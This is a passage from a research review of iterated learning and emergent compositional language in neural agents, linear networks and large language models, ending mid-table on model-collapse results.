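The second language is also more ambiguous, with only 44 distinct signals for the 64 objects, while the first has 63. Agents can play well with an ambiguous language because the listener chooses from only a few candidates. With five candidates, an object that shares its signal with one other object would appear alongside it in only about 6% of rounds, and the listener would still guess right in half of those. The game's pressure for distinct signals is therefore weaker than it looks, and replacing the agents seems to have helped keep signals distinct too.

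The more practical test is whether agents can name objects that they never met in training. Ren and colleagues held back some of the 64 objects and measured success on those alone:

| Agents replaced in each generation | 8 objects held back | 32 objects held back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Listener only | 9% | 12% |
| Speaker only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

All four versions succeeded in at least 94% of rounds with familiar objects, so they differ in how they handle new ones. Replacing the speaker matters much more than replacing the listener, which makes sense because the speaker passes the language from one generation to the next. The result also held with larger alphabets. Topographic similarity still reached about 0.8 with 72 symbols instead of eight.

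### Newcomers who learn by playing

The other two designs have no phase in which a newcomer imitates recorded signals. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2019), two agents play a game through a short dialogue. One sees an object whose colour, shape and style (such as dotted) each have four possible values. The other must find out two of these attributes, for example colour and shape, over two rounds of exchanging single symbols. Five agents of each kind play with random partners, and at regular intervals the program replaces one of each kind with an untrained network. The newcomer earns rewards sooner if it adopts the signals its partners already use, so the language passes on without explicit teaching.

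Cogswell and colleagues tested the agents on pairs of values that had never occurred together in training. For example, the agents might have seen green objects and dotted objects but never green dotted ones. Replacing agents raised accuracy from 13% to 46% in the best configuration, though the best agents still failed more than half the time. Guessing would give about 6%, since the questioner had to get two four-way answers right. Agents without replacement trained for just as long, so extra practice does not explain the gain.

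It made no consistent difference whether the program replaced agents at random, replaced the oldest, or usually replaced the least successful. Populations in which no agents were replaced usually did better than single pairs, but the difference was clear in only some settings. Raviv and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in groups of people, where having more partners was associated with more structure.

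Cogswell and colleagues also checked that newcomers inherited the language. Agents in the same population used similar signals for the same objects, unlike agents from separate runs. In one population, a recently created agent and an older one led their partner to make the same mistakes about green circles, purple circles and red triangles.

Li and Bowling replaced only the listener. One speaker played with 50 listeners in turn, each starting untrained and playing for 6,000 training steps. For comparison, another speaker kept the same listener for all 300,000 steps. Li and Bowling expected that a speaker who has to teach its language repeatedly would drift towards a language that is easy to teach. They had already found that listeners learn a hand-made compositional language much faster than shuffled versions of it.

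Over 1,000 runs of each kind, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 when the listener was replaced and fell to 0.51 when it was not. New listeners also learned the languages from the runs with replacement more quickly. The effect is reliable but small, and on average the languages were far from perfectly regular. Li and Bowling note that their setup differs from iterated learning because the speaker never has to learn the language from anyone. The low scores fit Ren and colleagues' finding that replacing only the listener does little to improve the naming of new objects.

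Similarity stayed at about 0.56 when ten listeners were replaced one at a time, but rose to 0.59 when all ten were replaced together. Li and Bowling trace this to the bonus for variety. When the only listener is new, success drops to 20% and the speaker gets little reward, so the bonus dominates and the speaker tries other signals. Replacing one listener in ten lowers success only to about 82%, which gives the speaker little reason to change. If this is right, part of the benefit comes from making the speaker explore, a different mechanism from the one in human chains. The benefit also depends on the settings, since halving the bonus made exploration too weak for new listeners to have a visible effect.

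The three designs differ in which agents the program replaces and how the newcomers learn:

| Design | Agents replaced | How newcomers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Speaker and listener together | Brief training on recorded signals, then play |
| Cogswell and colleagues | One questioner and one answerer out of five each | Play with experienced partners |
| Li and Bowling | Listener only | Play with the same speaker |

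All three give the networks objects that the researchers have already divided into features such as colour and shape. Perkins points out that such input is already compositional, so the agents may only have copied its structure into their signals. The same worry applies to the pictures in the human experiments.

### A more modest result

Perkins tried to stay closer to the original simulations. In each generation, a teacher network named 40% of the training meanings, and a student network learned from these pairs. When Perkins simply replaced Kirby's rule-based learner with a neural network, the language collapsed until nearly all meanings had the same signal. Removing repeated signals before each lesson, as in the 2008 experiment with people, barely helped. Perkins suggests that a network copies imperfectly and smooths over differences each time, so the differences disappear after many generations.

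Perkins prevented the collapse by also training each student to recover meanings from its own signals, as the Bristol model does. Chains then ran for five generations, with two sets of meanings. The smaller set had two features with 33 values each, and the larger had five features with ten values each, for a total of 100,000 meanings. In one version of the training, the listener received the speaker's probabilities for each symbol, and in the other it received only the chosen symbols.

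| Meanings | What the listener receives | Topographic similarity, without and with iterated learning | Accuracy on unseen meanings, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,089 | Probabilities | 0.23, 0.30 | 97%, 98% |
| 1,089 | Symbols | 0.18, 0.24 | 39%, 52% |
| 100,000 | Probabilities | 0.22, 0.28 | 97%, 56% |
| 100,000 | Symbols | 0.17, 0.28 | 65%, 45% |

Topographic similarity rose in every case but never exceeded 0.30. With the larger set of meanings, accuracy on unseen meanings fell as similarity rose. Perkins suggests that the speaker's signals may have become more regular while the listener's interpretation of them became less regular. This would lower accuracy, which depends on both agents, without lowering topographic similarity, which reflects only the speaker's behaviour.

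The settings may also be partly responsible. Perkins lists signals of six symbols from an alphabet of four, which gives 4,096 possible signals, far too few for 100,000 meanings. A listener that received only symbols could hardly have reached 97%, so the agents in the other version must have encoded information in the probabilities. Topographic similarity can't measure this information if it compares signals symbol by symbol. The fact that the two scores moved in opposite directions is therefore a good reason to report both, but it is weaker evidence that more regular languages generalise worse.

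Perkins also used pictures of one, two or three coloured shapes. Iterated learning improved both similarity and accuracy in all three cases, although with three shapes similarity rose only from 0.04 to 0.19 and accuracy from 18% to 23%. Most of the gain came in the first two or three generations. Ren and colleagues ran their chains for 80 generations with far fewer objects. These factors, along with the training method, could all contribute to the difference between the two studies' results.

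### Naming new things without a compositional language

The original argument for iterated learning links compositionality to generalisation. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested this link in networks that never had to pass their language on. The listener had to reconstruct every feature of the object instead of picking it from a few candidates. Objects had two to four features with four to 100 values each, and the researchers held out 10% of the combinations for testing.

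When there were enough combinations, the agents named unseen objects almost perfectly, but their languages were often not compositional by any of three measures. These included topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, which measures whether each position in a signal carries information about just one feature. In one setting with many successful runs, languages with over 98% accuracy on unseen objects scored from 0.02 to 0.72 on positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 on topographic similarity.

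Chaabouni and colleagues found a significant correlation between accuracy on unseen objects and at least one compositionality measure in only four of 141 settings, about what chance would produce. But most settings had ten runs or fewer, so a correlation had to be around 0.8 to count as significant, and the test could easily miss a moderate link. The spread of compositionality scores among languages with near-perfect accuracy is more convincing evidence.

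In one of the languages analyzed, the agents could name new objects even though no position in the signal had a fully consistent meaning. The objects had two features and the signals had three positions. The listener got the first feature right 89% of the time from the third position alone, and the other feature right 68% of the time from the second position alone. The first position had no meaning of its own, but it settled the cases that the other two left ambiguous.

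Denamganaï and Walker found no link between compositionality and generalisation in their picture game either, although they used much smaller training sets. Ren and colleagues, however, report a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success with unseen objects. They varied how long the new agents trained, and training too briefly or too long lowers both scores. Chaabouni and colleagues compared runs with identical settings, which is a stricter test of whether one property depends on the other.

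Part of the study by Chaabouni and colleagues supports a role for transmission. When they froze the speakers and trained new listeners, the listeners learned the more compositional languages faster and understood more unseen combinations. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was as high as 0.87 for listeners of the original design, and 0.35 for a very different type of network. Of the languages with a positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% scored above 80% on unseen objects. A compositional language is therefore a fairly reliable way to generalise, but not the only way, and its clearest advantage is that new listeners learn it more easily. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that such a language may arise by chance and then last because it is easy to pass on.

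### Describing what no single picture shows

*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026) gives agents a harder perceptual task. Speakers watch simulated videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces, and they have to infer its friction and elasticity from how it moves. Each property has five possible values. The speakers send a signal of two symbols for each ball, with five options per symbol. A listener receives the signals for two balls and has to judge which has more friction and which is more elastic. The speakers work from the output of a vision network that was not trained on the task or the signals, and they are never told the true values.

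This version of iterated learning follows Li and Bowling's design. The program keeps the speaker and replaces all three listeners every 40 passes through the data. Kaszyński counted a run as compositional if its positional disentanglement was above 0.4, because the runs fell into two groups, one above that value and one below it.

| Training | Compositional runs |
|---|---|
| New listeners at regular intervals | 43 of 80 (54%) |
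| No iterated learning | 20% |
| Pressure for short signals, no iterated learning | 0% |

The last row uses LazImpa, which rewards speakers for short signals and makes listeners guess after each symbol. It was designed to make signals efficient, not compositional, and signals here always had two symbols, so there was little to shorten. Its failure suggests that rewarding short signals alone is not enough for this task, but the result is weak evidence about tasks where signals can vary in length. The runs with new listeners also had three listeners at once, which may explain some of their advantage over the runs without iterated learning.

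Agents in compositional runs were correct on 79.3% of unseen combinations of friction and elasticity, and agents in the other runs on 75.9%. Weighted by the number of runs, the average is 77.7%, the same as Kaszyński reports without iterated learning. New listeners thus made the signals more regular but did not make the agents better at new combinations on average, as one would expect from Chaabouni and colleagues' results.

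However, a regular language could also be used for a new task. Kaszyński froze a compositional speaker and trained a new listener to answer whether one ball's elasticity exceeded the other's friction, a question the speaker had never trained on. The listener was right 93.8% of the time. Blanking out the symbol for a relevant property lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while blanking out an irrelevant one lowered it by less than three. This is better evidence than a correlation score that the symbols have separate meanings.

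### Why groups of speakers were more reliable

Kaszyński's most striking result came from splitting each video among several speakers, so that each saw only part of it and sent its own two symbols. All 80 runs with four speakers and all 20 with three were compositional. With four speakers, the scores were nearly perfect and accuracy on unseen combinations rose to 98.3%. The speakers never talked to one another, so they are not a community like the groups in Raviv and colleagues' experiments.

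Kaszyński attributes the result to how the speakers divide the work. Giving them random frames instead of consecutive ones made almost no difference, so the speakers did not need to see different stages of the movement. A single speaker with a longer signal did much worse, with 35% of runs compositional. Kaszyński says this signal matched the four speakers' total capacity, but it had four symbols while they had eight between them, so their extra capacity could explain part of the gain.

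The study also does not report results for four speakers without iterated learning, so it is unclear how much of the four-speaker system's reliability depends on new listeners.

Four speakers also did better than one on real videos of falling objects, with 90% of ten runs compositional compared with 20%. The scores for structure were lower than in the simulation, and accuracy was no better than with two speakers. When agents had to identify the category of a photograph, they memorised a code for each category and did little better than chance on new categories. As in the experiments with triangles, regular parts appeared most readily when the things to describe varied along a few shared features.

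### A different bottleneck

Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, point out that most neural versions of iterated learning limit how much students can extract from their examples, rather than how many examples they see. The limit comes from short training, low-capacity signals or noisy copying.

| Study | Main limit on newcomers |
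|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Rounds of training on recorded signals |
| Li and Bowling | 6,000 training steps per listener |
| Kaszyński | 40 passes through the data per set of listeners, and a small set of possible signals |
| Perkins | Signals for only 40% of the training meanings, chosen afresh in each generation |

Each of Li and Bowling's listeners played 100 games in every training step, which comes to nearly 19,000 games for each of the 32 objects. With the best settings, a new speaker in Ren and colleagues' chain trained on each object only about 30 times. Neither lacked examples, and an unusual signal disappears only if the network doesn't have time to learn it.

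Ren and colleagues held the same objects out of training in every generation. These objects test whether a finished language extends to new objects, but they do not restore the bottleneck of the original models, in which each learner misses different words. No generation passed on signals for the held-out objects, so their absence could not remove irregular words from the language.

A limit on time also favours compositional languages, because every blue thing gives a learner more practice with the symbol for blue. But this effect depends much more on what networks happen to learn first. Cornish's participants who saw all 27 pairs still made their language more regular, which may be a similar effect in humans, caused by limited memory.

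Elberg and colleagues also tested how much standard iterated learning adds when speakers encode images of coloured objects or of a robot arm and listeners reconstruct them. Training each new speaker to imitate the old one's signals raised topographic similarity from 0.244 to 0.257 for the coloured objects and from 0.133 to 0.135 for the robot arm. When they instead trained new speakers to use any signals that would produce the same reconstructed image as the old speaker's, similarity rose to 0.283 and 0.156. The gains were consistent over ten runs but small, and similarity stayed far below the 0.94 that Ren and colleagues reached with 64 objects.

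The Bristol model is the closest neural equivalent of the original bottleneck because its learners see only a small share of the meanings, but its agents do not play a referential game. To separate the effect of seeing few different examples from the effect of limited training time, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other constant, in the same agents.

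## Why might neural networks keep the regular parts of a language and lose the rest?

Most of the neural chains use short training, which can make a language more regular only if the networks learn its regular parts first. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, worked out when this happens, using networks simple enough to solve mathematically.

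### A language as a set of patterns

A linear network only multiplies and adds. A meaning goes in as a list of numbers, such as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and a signal comes out as another list. The weights, the numbers that the network adjusts as it learns, form a matrix W:

signal = W × meaning

W is therefore the network's language. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits a matrix like W into separate patterns called modes. Each mode links one way the inputs vary to one way the outputs vary, and its strength reflects how much of the data it accounts for.

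In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates the animals from the plants, since both animals can move. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

Jarvis and colleagues apply the same idea to a vocabulary. Each object has features with two values, such as shape and colour, and a unique identity label. Each signal combines a description, like "the small red square", with an arbitrary name, like "the bic". A link between colour and one part of the description involves every object, whereas an arbitrary name involves only one. For every dataset of this form, the strongest modes connect the shared features to the description.

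### One layer forgets everything

Training starts with weights close to zero. In a network with one layer of weights, the strength of each mode then follows this equation:

strength at time t = target × (1 − e^(−δt)) + starting strength × e^(−δt)

All the modes start growing at once, each toward its strength in the training data. A mode's speed depends on δ, which measures how much the inputs vary along that mode, but not on how strongly the mode links meanings to signals. The unit of time absorbs the learning rate.

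In the chain, each network stops training early and produces signals for all the objects, and the next network learns from those signals. Its target is whatever strength the previous network reached:

strength in generation G = strength in generation G−1 × (1 − e^(−δt)) + starting strength × e^(−δt)

Every mode loses strength in each generation and never regains it. The chain therefore ends up at the tiny random weights each network starts with, much as a chain of Bayesian samplers ends up at its prior.

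### Two layers forget selectively

A second layer does not let a linear network express anything new, because two matrices multiplied together are just another matrix. It does change how the network learns. Each layer's adjustments now depend on the other layer's weights, so a mode grows slowly while both are near zero and then takes off. If δ is 1, the equation is

strength at time t = s / (1 + (s/a − 1) × e^(−2st))

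where s is the target and a is the starting strength. The target now appears in the exponent, so strong modes take off sooner.

Suppose a language has two patterns, a shared one with a strength of 3 and an idiosyncratic one with a strength of 1. Each network starts with both patterns at 0.001 and stops training at t = 4. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Generation | One layer: shared | One layer: idiosyncratic | Two layers: shared | Two layers: idiosyncratic |
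|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.01 |

With one layer, both patterns lose about 2% per generation, so the shared pattern stays three times as strong as the idiosyncratic one. With two layers, the first learner acquires three quarters of the idiosyncratic pattern. The second learner therefore has a weaker target, which it learns more slowly, and it acquires only about a third of what the first one learned. By the third generation the idiosyncratic pattern has almost disappeared.

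The shared pattern would eventually be lost too, because the equation never quite reaches its target. By the same arithmetic, it would last about 400,000 generations. Jarvis and colleagues treat a mode as learned once it comes within a small distance of its target, which is reasonable for chains of any realistic length.

Adding layers sharpens the contrast only up to a depth of about 1 − 2 ln(a), where a is the starting strength. For a starting strength of 0.001, that is roughly 15 layers.

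A network that has lost an idiosyncratic pattern still has to produce a signal, so it uses the patterns it has kept. Jarvis and colleagues compare this to a child who learns the ending of "nicest" and says "goodest". In Wits University's *AI model sheds light on language evolution*, Jarvis gives the example of children who learn that birds have wings and conclude that penguins can fly. Later experience usually corrects a child, but in a chain of learners the mistake becomes part of the next learner's data.

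### Could one well-timed learner do the same?

In the example, a single two-layer network would do nearly as well if training stopped at the right moment. When the shared pattern reaches 99% of its strength, at about t = 2.1, the idiosyncratic one has reached only 6%.

This fails when the strengths are closer. If they are 3 and 2, the weaker pattern has already reached 69% by that time. A chain of learners can still separate them. If each generation stops at t = 3, the first learner acquires nearly all of both patterns, but after 13 generations the weaker one has fallen below 0.1% while the shared one remains above 99.9%. Jarvis and colleagues prove that no single stopping point is guaranteed to remove only the unwanted modes, but that enough generations will.

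The stopping time still has to suit the language. At t = 1, the first learner would acquire only 12% of the shared pattern, and the chain would lose both that pattern and the rest of the language. The networks of Ren and colleagues had the same problem when each new speaker trained for only 100 rounds. Nothing in the linear model rewards distinct signals, so the modeller prevents this loss by choosing a suitable stopping time, where other studies use communication or a filter.

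Jarvis and colleagues checked their equations against simulated networks that learned signals for eight objects. The objects had three features, but the description expressed only two of them. Over ten generations, the two-layer chain removed the weakest kind of mode and left the two stronger kinds unchanged.

If the chain removes the middle kind too, only the two described features still affect the signal, so the eight objects share four signals. The part of the signal that held the arbitrary names remains, but pairs of objects now share its values, so it repeats the description in another form. Jarvis and colleagues count the result as compositional because it needs no more modes than the description alone. They note that the chain preserves all distinctions only when the description covers every feature.

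### What the model leaves out

Iterated learning rewrites the signals but not the meanings. The identity labels therefore remain in the input, and the network keeps using them even when producing the description. This is a problem for new objects, whose labels the network has never seen. With the simulation's settings, the formulas imply that the labels supply 60% of the network's response to a feature. An earlier paper on the same kind of data, *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), found that only a network with completely separate parts for the two kinds of input and output avoided the problem.

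A larger vocabulary also helps. Each added feature doubles the number of objects and shrinks the labels' share, which falls to about 1% with ten features (1,024 objects). Jarvis and colleagues conclude that networks tend towards using features systematically as the vocabulary grows. However, this improvement occurs within each learner rather than through transmission, and it depends on the features combining freely while the labels stay equally prominent.

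The model does not cover learning from a small sample, which was the bottleneck in the original simulations. Each network trains on every object and is limited only by training time. Jarvis and colleagues expect the shared patterns to survive sampling too, because a learner can identify them from a few examples. With three features, three suitably different objects out of eight are enough. This argument is plausible and is the same as the one in the stability formula, but the theorems do not cover it.

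The theory also explains only how a chain could isolate regularities, not where they come from. Any structure in the final language must already be present in the first one, whereas people and rule-learning programs built structure from random words by extending chance resemblances.

Finally, the signals are continuous, so the idiosyncratic pattern can fade as each network passes on a fainter version of it. A person who half remembers *kamo*, by contrast, either says it or says something else. If speakers had to choose whole words, a pattern at three quarters of its strength might still produce the right word, and the next learner would receive it at full strength. Jarvis and colleagues kept the signals continuous to make the equations solvable, and they think their conclusions would probably hold for discrete signals.

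### Why simpler languages are faster to learn

Yi Ren, who led the 2020 study of neural chains, has studied learning speed in nonlinear networks. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes an experiment with four objects (a blue or red box or circle) and signals of two binary symbols, which allow 256 languages. Ren trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on each language separately. Eight of the languages are compositional, with one symbol for colour and the other for shape, in either order. Sixteen are holistic, four are degenerate, and the remaining 228 are mixtures.

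The network learned degenerate languages fastest, then compositional ones, then holistic ones. Ren's explanation, as in the 2020 study, is that each update also changes the network's output for similar objects, which helps only when those objects share symbols.

A simple count is consistent with this order. Four pairs of objects share a feature, and each signal has two symbols, so the side effect could be right in eight places. It is right in all eight for a degenerate language, four for a compositional one and two for a holistic one.

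Speed alone thus favours degenerate languages, and something similar can happen in the linear theory. In the example with the canary and the rose, the strongest mode is the one all four items share. If training were short enough, it could be the only one to survive.

Ren also measured how well the length of a language's shortest description predicted learning time. Shorter descriptions went with faster learning in 13 of 16 combinations of input, network, error measure and optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), with correlations between 0.44 and 0.69. The exceptions all involved a ResNet, a common type of image network. One showed no relationship, and with the Adam optimizer the relationship reversed, so simpler languages are not always learned faster, even in this tiny setting.

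In an earlier proof about repeated learning, Ren, Galkin, Danica Sutherland and colleagues (2023, *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*) analysed a simple model in which each generation multiplies the strength of a pattern by d/(d + c). Here d depends on the model's measure of similarity between inputs, and c on how much error is allowed in training. If c stays at 0.5, a pattern with d = 3 keeps 21% of its strength after ten generations and one with d = 1 keeps 2%. All patterns fade, as in the one-layer network, but those with a larger d fade more slowly. The researchers add that too many generations would leave a solution too simple to be useful unless the networks also had a task to perform.

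The same paper tested the idea on images of coloured objects, where a ResNet had to estimate a quantity from unfamiliar combinations of colours and size. With half of the combinations available for training, the error (in thousandths) was 7.9 with ordinary training and 7.5 with iterated learning, a negligible difference. Adding a layer that pushed the network's internal code towards discrete choices reduced the error to 5.2 with ordinary training and 1.3 with iterated learning. On a dataset of simple shapes, iterated learning more than halved the error without the extra layer. The continuous version, which is easier to treat mathematically, may therefore poorly reflect how practical networks behave, since discrete codes seem to make a large difference there.

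### From linear networks to larger ones

A theorem shows that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce error, can separate strong patterns from weak ones in linear networks without any built-in preference for short grammars. It does not establish that a large nonlinear network does the same. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews the nonlinear models that theorists can solve and concludes that each gives only a partial account.

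*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks often learn simple solutions before complex ones. But a simple solution there is one that a network can express with few hidden units, which is not the same as having reusable words for colour and shape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes it as an open problem to prove that deeper networks learn in such stages throughout training.

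Evidence also comes from agents that play a signalling game. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) reports that the same compositional mappings persisted from one generation to the next while the rest of the language fluctuated and weakened. The linear theory would predict this, but the paper attributes most of the improvement to the phase in which agents play the game, and the linear model has no such phase.

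The order of learning also depends on the optimizer. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with Muon, a faster optimizer used to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4. In two-layer linear networks, gradient descent learns the modes one by one, strongest first. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed, so the weakest finish first.

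They then trained linear networks on 14 of the 49 combinations of seven input sources and seven kinds of output. Networks trained with gradient descent learned the rule common to all the combinations and could handle the other 35. Those trained with the simplified Muon learned the 14 perfectly but failed on most of the rest.

If their theorem holds in every generation, a chain of learners that used the simplified Muon would keep its idiosyncratic patterns in full. For example, if the shared pattern has a strength of 3, the idiosyncratic one has a strength of 1, and each learner stops when a growing pattern reaches 2, the first learner would acquire all of the idiosyncratic pattern but only two thirds of the shared one. Every later learner would copy that language exactly.

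## Do language models show the same pull towards compositional language?

Neural agents that invent signals usually start with random connections, whereas a large language model has already been trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text in many human languages. It can therefore pick up an invented vocabulary from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers have used such models to study whether regular languages are easier to learn, what happens to an invented vocabulary passed along a chain, and what happens to ordinary English when each model learns from text that an earlier one wrote.

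### Learning languages of different regularity

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024), in *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, taught the same ten languages to people, to a language model and to new neural networks. Nobody had designed the languages to be regular or irregular. They came from groups of people who named 23 scenes of moving shapes in a game like the one that produced *hakima*. Their topographic similarity ranged from 0.09 to 0.85. An irregular language might call a shape *kuim* when it moved one way and *goom* when it moved another, while a regular one used *fest-ii* and *fest-ui*.

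There were three kinds of learner:

- A hundred adults, ten for each language, practised over several rounds.
- GPT-3.5, in the version called text-davinci-003, received a prompt with 23 lines, each giving a shape, an angle and a word. A last line gave only a shape and an angle, and the model filled in the word. The prompt contained no instructions.
- A thousand recurrent networks, which read and write one letter at a time, started from random connections. Each trained for 100 rounds on the same kinds of exercise as the people: seeing words with their scenes, picking the scene for a word, and writing the word for a scene.

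The learners then named the 23 scenes again, along with new ones. A new scene has no correct name, so Galke and colleagues measured whether each learner's new words followed the pattern of its words for familiar scenes. They did this by correlating differences in meaning with differences in spelling, over pairs of one familiar scene and one new one. The more structured the language, the higher this score was for all three kinds of learner. These are some of their names for new scenes:

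| Structure of the language | Scene | Person | Recurrent network | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Shape 2 at 360° | *kokoke* | *seefe* | *tik-tik* |
| Middle | Shape 3 at 60° | *powi* | *powu-u-u* | *powee* |
| High | Shape 1 at 315° | *wef-ks* | *wef-kks* | *wef-kks* |

On familiar scenes, people got 33% of the words wrong, the recurrent networks 14% and GPT-3.5 7%. GPT-3.5's score is weak evidence of learning because it only had to copy the right answer from its prompt, so naming new scenes is the better test.

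By round 60, the recurrent networks could reproduce every language fairly well, which fits Ren and colleagues' finding that networks also copy irregular words if they train for long enough. The regular languages' advantage on familiar words was shrinking by then, but their advantage on new scenes kept growing.

In the early rounds, moderately structured languages often did best. One of them had a marker for diagonal movement that didn't specify which diagonal, so one word covered two kinds of scene. Having fewer distinctions made the language easier to learn. The same pressure towards ambiguity shrank the vocabularies in the 2008 chains without a filter.

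Galke and colleagues included the recurrent networks because adults and GPT-3.5 already knew other languages, which might have caused the advantage. The networks knew none and had the same advantage, so earlier exposure to language isn't needed for it. However, they received each scene as six numbers, four for the shape and two for the direction, so the meanings were already divided into features.

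They also reanalysed an existing test in which models produce the forms of made-up words in many natural languages, as an English speaker who learns "wug" can produce "wugs". The models were less accurate in more irregular languages, with a correlation of −0.96. Natural languages differ in much besides irregularity, so the ten invented languages are better evidence about the cause.

The study tested only one language model, GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Each learner also learned a finished language and did not pass it on to another learner, so the experiment cannot show that a chain of learners would make an irregular language more regular.

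### Passing an invented vocabulary from model to model

In *Searching for Structure* (2024), Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef ran six chains of eight generations, using copies of Meta's Llama 3 70B as learners. The agents learned a holistic vocabulary and then used it in a referential game. Only the agent with the most structured vocabulary passed its vocabulary on to the next generation.

The vocabularies gained enough structure for two agents to communicate successfully, and transmission made them easier to learn. But the changes over the generations were not those of a language becoming compositional:

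| Measure | Early in the chains | Late in the chains |
|---|---|---|
| Structure score | 9.62 | 10.5 (not a significant rise) |
| Share of signals that were unique | 0.707 | 0.519 |

Signals also grew longer. The rule for choosing which vocabulary to pass on should have increased structure even if the learners contributed none, so the small increase is weak evidence for a pull towards regularity.

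The early score is too high to be a correlation, so it must be on a scale like that of the 2008 experiments, where unrelated words score about 0. If so, most of the structure was there almost from the start, and the first agents had added it to a holistic vocabulary by themselves. The human chains took several generations to reach that level of structure.

*From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) summarises this study as showing that holistic languages acquire compositional structure across generations, which is a stronger claim than the figures support. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites it for its degenerate vocabularies, together with a 2025 follow-up by the same group that compared people, models and mixed pairs. Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the ambiguity to learning without any pressure to communicate, which is hard to accept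 because the agents were playing a communication game. More likely, the game allowed agents to use the same word for different meanings, as it did for the neural agents that Ren and colleagues never replaced.

### A newer model with no generations

Talebirad and colleagues observed this in a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. A sender and a receiver, both copies of the model, played 200 rounds with eight objects that were red or blue, circular or square, and small or large. In each round the sender described one of four objects in a short string of letters, and the receiver guessed which it was. Both then learned the right answer. The agents passed nothing to a new generation, so the experiment varied what they could remember instead.

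In the main comparison, a signal had three letters from an alphabet of three, which allows 27 signals. All agents saw their last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook that they rewrote after every round, and others read a public table of successful signals that the program compiled. There were three runs of each kind, and these are averages for the last 50 rounds:

| Memory | Correct guesses | Topographic similarity | Objects that shared a signal |
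|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 rounds only | 66% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook | 65% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Public table | 83% | 0.00 | 25% |

Receivers chose among four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The agents with the least memory had the most structured signals but also the most ambiguous ones, even though the prompt had told senders to give different objects distinct codes. Their receivers relied on the set of candidates to work out which object was meant. The most successful agents had what amounted to a memorised list. With only three runs, the differences in topographic similarity are unreliable (the score of 0.35 has a standard deviation of 0.23).

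A perfect code would have needed one letter for colour, one for shape and one for size. Talebirad and colleagues found that coordination was fragile with a two-letter alphabet, which allows exactly eight such signals, although that limit might be expected to force the agents to find the perfect code. Agents with notebooks did better when more signals were available, reaching 87% with 25 possible signals. In some runs with more signals, senders put colour and shape in separate positions.

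So a model that can explain what a compositional code is does not reliably invent one when a list is enough. The fixed pairs of people in the 2015 experiment behaved similarly with their 12 pictures. The experiment with models had no new learner who had to acquire the code, so it leaves open what one would have changed.

The newest models have taken part in chains that pass on something other than a language. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), eight agents took turns playing a small game world whose rules they had to discover, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. The models included gpt-6-astra and gpt-6.1-sol. After eight agents, the chain had got about as far as a single agent with a full memory did in four games.

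For those two models, a fact that was correct in one note was also correct in the next 89% and 87% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. When the writers could read the records of all earlier games, they recovered most of the loss on the hardest worlds, with notes still limited to 300 characters.

Learners in this chain pass on their conclusions, whereas learners in a language chain pass on examples. In the 2008 experiments, a participant could find a regularity in the vocabulary that the previous speaker had not noticed, but a note contains only what its writer understood. The result therefore does not predict what the same models would do with invented words. *GlossoGen* (Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent language among interacting language models.

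### Training on earlier models' text

When developers train each new language model on text the previous one wrote, rare words and constructions disappear and the output becomes more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse. Guo and colleagues treat it as iterated learning with ordinary English as the language.

Guo and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023. Each chain began with 50,000 passages of human-written text. They trained a model on these passages and had it write 50,000 of its own, which became the training data for the next generation, up to the tenth. Every generation started from the same original model, so changes could accumulate only in the text. They ran each condition five times.

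Their compositionality score adapts topographic similarity to sentences by comparing differences in meaning (who does what to whom) with differences in grammatical structure. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another have the same roles, and they have the same structure too if both name the giver first, then the gift, then the recipient. A text scores highly if sentences with similar roles consistently have similar structures. Human-written collections score 0.43 on average. As a second measure, the models translated unfamiliar sentences into logical formulas after seeing five examples.

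In some chains, a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, graded the passages, and only the best 70% went on to the next generation. The grade depended on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it could be summarised faithfully. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B:

| Generation | Score, no filter | Score, quality filter | Correct formulas, no filter | Correct formulas, quality filter |
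|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 34% | 34% |
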